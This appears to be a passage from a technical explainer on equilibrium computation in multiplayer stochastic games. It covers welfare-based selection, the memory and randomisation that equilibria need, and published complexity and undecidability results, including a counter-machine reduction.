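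Adding the missing memory to the model doesn't fix the algorithm. Suppose the first round leads to a clean state if both players chose C and to a tainted state otherwise, and the second-round game is the same in both states. The players can then get 7 each while remembering only the step, by playing D in the clean state and P in the tainted one. But the welfare rule still selects (D, D) in both states, because its welfare is 6 and that of (P, P) is 2, so the algorithm still returns 12.

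There is a good argument for the weaker reading. After a deviation, neither player gains by abandoning the punishment alone, so the threat is credible in the sense of subgame perfection. But both would rather play (D, D) than punish each other, so if they can talk, they will agree to skip the punishment, and the threat won't deter deviation. Benoît and Krishna studied this kind of renegotiation in 1993. In the two-round game, only playing (D, D) in both rounds survives it, and this is the equilibrium the algorithm finds. If a designer writes both programs and the programs can't renegotiate, though, 14 is the more useful answer.

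However, under the weaker reading, the sum over several rounds can depend on how the program breaks ties, even though the largest sum within one round is unique. Suppose the last round has two equilibria, with payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3), and player 1 can end the game before that round with payoffs (2, 0). The two equilibria tie under the welfare rule. If the program keeps (3, 1), player 1 plays on and the sum is 4. If it keeps (1, 3), player 1 ends the game and the sum is 2.

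The two readings also differ in turn-based games where players only want to reach a target. Player 1 wants to catch a flight, and player 2 wants to get into a flat that player 1 has the key to. Player 2 first decides whether to drive player 1 to the airport. Player 1 then decides whether to hand over the key. If player 2 gets the key, they get into the flat with probability 0.9 if they drove player 1, and with probability 1 if they didn't.

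Player 1 has already caught or missed the flight when deciding about the key, so player 1 is indifferent. With the one-bit switch, an indifferent player helps the other one, so player 2 stays at home and the values are (0, 1). If player 1 instead keeps the key after missing the flight, player 2 drives and the values are (1, 0.9). Both profiles are subgame-perfect, but the values sum to 1 in the first and 1.9 in the second.

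### Remembering who deviated

In the two-round game, (P, P) punishes both players, so they only have to remember that somebody deviated. In other games, players have to remember who it was. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, give an example with three players and no chance moves. Players 1 and 2 decide one after the other whether to let play continue or to call in player 0. If neither calls, player 0 wins alone. If one of them calls, player 0 loses and chooses whether player 1 or player 2 wins.

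Player 0 can win for certain by planning to choose whichever player didn't call. Neither player then gains by calling. The plan is credible because Player 0 is indifferent after a call. It needs one bit of memory because the state after a call doesn't show who made it.

Without that bit, the game still has memoryless equilibria, but player 0 has no chance of winning in any of them. If player 0 would choose player 2 with positive probability, player 2 gains by calling. Otherwise, player 1 wins for certain by calling.

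Memory cannot always replace randomisation either. In another of their examples, player 0 wins as soon as players 1 and 2 have both agreed to play on, and must then name one of them as a second winner. Each of them could instead have left earlier and won with some positive probability of at most 1/2. If player 0 tosses a fair coin, both are willing to stay. If player 0 is deterministic, the same player is always named, and the other one leaves. Memory does not help because player 0 always sees the same history before choosing.

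### Finding an equilibrium with required values

In these examples, we look for an equilibrium with a particular outcome. More generally, we can ask whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player's value lies between given bounds, which computer scientists call the constrained existence problem. Finding the best welfare is a problem of the same type.

According to Alluwaym and colleagues, in turn-based games without chance where players use deterministic strategies, the problem for Nash equilibria is NP-complete whether the players want to reach targets or stay in safe sets. This means a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but probably can't find one quickly in every case. For subgame-perfect equilibria in these games, the problem is PSPACE-complete with either type of objective.

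For Nash equilibria with targets, the program needs to find a play that visits the targets of all the required winners and never enters a state from which a losing player could force a win. If a player leaves this play, the others cooperate to stop that player. Between two new targets, the play never has to visit a state twice. The players therefore need to remember how many targets they have visited, the previous state and, after a deviation, who deviated. With $n$ players and $S$ states, this takes at most $(n+1)S + n$ memory values, or 43 for three players and ten states. James Main, one of Alluwaym's co-authors, proved in 2024 that an amount of memory depending only on the number of players is enough.

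Subgame perfection makes the problem harder because the game that remains from a state depends on which players have already won, and there can be up to $2^n$ sets of winners. This is probably why reachability is harder than parity, since whether a play satisfies a parity objective does not depend on any finite opening. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) report in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* that, for parity objectives, the problem with subgame-perfect equilibria is only NP-complete.

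They also show that subgame-perfect equilibria can require infinite memory even without chance moves. In their energy games, each player collects positive and negative rewards and wins if the running total never falls below 0. Some equilibrium payoffs in these games are possible only with infinite memory, and no algorithm can solve the constrained existence problem in general.

In games with chance moves, the problem is NP-complete if strategies must be memoryless and deterministic, and it is NP-hard even with two players. Randomised memoryless strategies are harder to analyse because the best values can be irrational. Ummels and Wojtczak build a four-player game with a transition probability $p$ in which player 3 can expect at most $\sqrt p$ if player 0 is to win for certain. An algorithm for this problem could therefore also compare sums of square roots with whole numbers, which has no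 known efficient method.

### A game that runs a computer program

Ummels and Wojtczak prove that the problem is undecidable for ten players who may use any strategies, even in turn-based games where every target ends the game and the only requirement is that player 0 wins with probability 1.

The proof turns a program into a game. The program has two counters and can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 or test whether a counter is 0. Programs of this kind can compute anything that other computers can, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether one runs forever. The game works as follows:

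1. Play follows the program one instruction at a time. After each instruction, play moves to a check of the first counter with probability 1/4 and to a check of the second with probability 1/4, and ends there. Otherwise the program continues.
2. Player 0 represents the counter value $i$ by reaching a marked state during the check with probability $c = 1/2^i$. Adding 1 to the counter therefore means halving $c$.
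3. Two watchers monitor each counter. Exactly one of them wins whenever play ends in a check of that counter, which happens with total probability 1/2. Their chances of winning therefore add up to 1/2.
4. Before each check, either watcher can quit. One of them then wins with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 1/6, and player 0 loses. These numbers also add up to 1/2, so both watchers stay only if their chances are exactly 1/3 and 1/6.
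5. The chances are right only if player 0 updates the counter correctly. If the instruction adds 1, the first watcher's chance of winning in the current check or the next is $\frac14 - \frac{c}{16} + \frac{c'}{8}$, where $c'$ is the new value. The remaining 1/12 comes from later checks, so this has to equal 1/4, which means that $c' = c/2$.

If the program stops, play reaches a point where player 0 can't win. So player 0 can win for certain in an equilibrium if and only if the program runs forever. The game also needs a player who chooses the next instruction after a test, and eight watchers. Each counter has one pair of watchers for odd steps and one for even steps, because a check compares two successive values.

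Ummels shows in his thesis that the result also holds for subgame-perfect equilibria. If anyone departs from the program, two watchers plan to quit. If one quits, the other wins with the same probability whether it stays or quits, so neither gains by staying and the threat is credible.

The same construction shows that players can need infinite memory. If the program adds 1 to a counter forever, player 0 has to produce the probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, all different, which no finite machine can do. Ummels and Wojtczak add an eleventh player, who wins whenever player 0 does but can instead take a certain win at the start, in which case player 0 loses. This game has a deterministic equilibrium in which player 0 wins for certain, but player 0 has no chance of winning in any finite-memory equilibrium.

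The question remains undecidable when restricted to finite memory, although the proof then uses 14 players. With deterministic strategies, a program can list all finite-memory profiles and check each one. It will find a suitable equilibrium if one exists, but may search forever if none does. If the players may use infinite memory, even such a search is impossible.

The proof depends on the watchers' exact chances of 1/3 and 1/6. If every player has to win with probability 0 or 1, the problem is solvable, and in polynomial time if the targets end the game. The task is then to decide whether some profile produces the required winners without ever reaching a state from which a losing player could still get a positive chance of winning against all the others. Threats turn such a profile into an equilibrium. Brice also makes the problem solvable by changing what the players want, and shows that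 it is NP-complete if each player is either extremely averse to risk or extremely inclined to it.

### Simultaneous moves

Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) prove in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* that when players move simultaneously and may randomise, it can be undecidable whether a game has any Nash equilibrium. This holds even if no particular outcome is required and players get rewards only when the game ends. If players may use only deterministic strategies, the problem is decidable, even when the equilibrium must achieve required values.

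Patricia Bouyer, Nicolas Markey and Daniel Stan discuss these results in *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016). The proof by Ummels and Wojtczak uses 14 players and no chance moves. Three players are enough if they see only the states and not each other's actions. Some endings have negative rewards, so a player may prefer endless play, which is worth 0. Without negative rewards, Bouyer, Markey and Stan knew of no game in their setting that lacks a Nash equilibrium, and their undecidability results need an extra condition.

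| Game | Strategies | Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based, no chance, reachability or safety | deterministic | Nash equilibrium with required values | NP-complete |
| Turn-based, no chance, reachability or safety | deterministic | subgame-perfect equilibrium with required values | PSPACE-complete |
| Turn-based with chance | deterministic, memoryless | Nash equilibrium with required values | NP-complete |
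| Turn-based with chance | finite memory | Nash equilibrium with required values | undecidable (14 players) |
| Turn-based with chance | any | Nash or subgame-perfect equilibrium with required values | undecidable (10 players) |
| Simultaneous moves, no chance | any | any Nash equilibrium | undecidable (14 players, or 3 if they don't see actions) |

### What the algorithm gives up

PRISM-games computes equilibria even though the general problem is undecidable. The stopping condition doesn't explain this, because the ten-player game also always stops. Each of its instructions leads to a final check with probability 1/2, unless a player ends the game earlier.

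The stopping condition does make approximation possible. If the watchers ignore gains below some $\varepsilon$, player 0 need not represent large counter values exactly, because a mistake in them changes the watchers' chances too little to matter. Henzinger and Thejaswini's algorithm decides the approximate version for stopping games, but can take exponential time.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoid the general problem by computing only the result of one selection rule instead of searching through all the equilibria. With a deadline, a reported sum of 12 means that a subgame-perfect equilibrium with that sum exists, but one with a sum of 13 may exist too. A user also can't ask for an equilibrium that favours a particular player. Without a deadline, the values may not converge, as in the keep-or-send game.

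With a deadline, there are only finitely many histories, so an exact search is possible in principle, but it takes a lot of computation. In the two-round game, the second round has three possible equilibria, and the players can choose any of them after each of the nine outcomes of the first round. This gives $3^9 = 19{,}683$ versions of the first round to solve, while the welfare rule requires solving only one. With ten rounds, there are $9^9$ histories before the last round, or about 387 million.

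A compromise is to fix the amount of memory in advance. Ummels points out that, for any fixed number of memory values, building the memory into the game and searching for a memoryless equilibrium with the required values takes polynomial space. Three memory values are enough for the punishing profile in the two-round game, so a search with three finds the 14 that step-by-step selection misses. A negative answer only rules out equilibria that use at most the chosen amount of memory.
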